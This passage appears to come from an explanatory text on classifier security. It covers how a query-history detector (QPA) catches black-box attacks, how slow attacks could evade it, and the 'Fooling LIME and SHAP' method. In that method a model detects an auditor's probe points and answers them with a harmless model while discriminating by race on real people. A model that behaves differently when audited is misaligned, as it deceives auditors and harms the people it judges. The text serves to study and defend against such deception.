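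QPA needed about 20 queries on average to detect an attack, compared with about 5 for the older systems, but this is still early in an attack. On ImageNet, QPA detected NES after about 18 queries, fewer than the 50 that the original NES attack used for a single gradient estimate. For Inception v3, even 18 perfectly measured slopes would give an estimate whose cosine similarity with the true gradient is below 0.01.

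QPA clears its history every 24 hours to save memory and computing time, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a slow attack might therefore escape detection. If an attacker could safely send only 17 related queries a day, the median NES attack on Inception v3, which needs 11,550 queries, would take nearly two years. An attack that needed only a few dozen queries would finish within days.

QPA wrongly flagged 0.04% of honest queries on average, or 400 a day for a service that receives a million. These errors may fall on users whose queries form clusters, such as someone who sends a burst of nearly identical photographs or who uses a method like LIME or SmoothGrad to find out why the classifier made a decision. A service that blocks local fits therefore blocks honest explanations as well as attacks. It must also keep a record derived from every user's inputs for as long as the query history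 lasts.

### Answering an explanation method differently

A model's owner can also use detection to deceive an auditor. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built a classifier that discriminates on real inputs but not on the points that LIME generates. (SHAP also explains a prediction by querying altered inputs.) They generated many points as LIME does, trained a second classifier to tell them from real data, and used its output to choose between a discriminatory model and a harmless one. In one demonstration, the system predicted criminal reoffending from race alone when the input was a real person. For suspected probe points it used an irrelevant feature, and LIME gave that feature as the reason for the decisions.

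This trick doesn't need a history of queries, because many of LIME's points individually look unlike real data. Some combine values that rarely occur together, such as a young adult with decades of convictions, and others are images with whole regions blacked out. A fit to these points then describes the innocent model, however many the auditor uses.

A point that differs from a real input by 0.001 per coordinate is much harder to recognise as artificial when seen in isolation. An auditor who samples that close to a real person's record and changes only continuous features will probably get answers from the model that made the decision.
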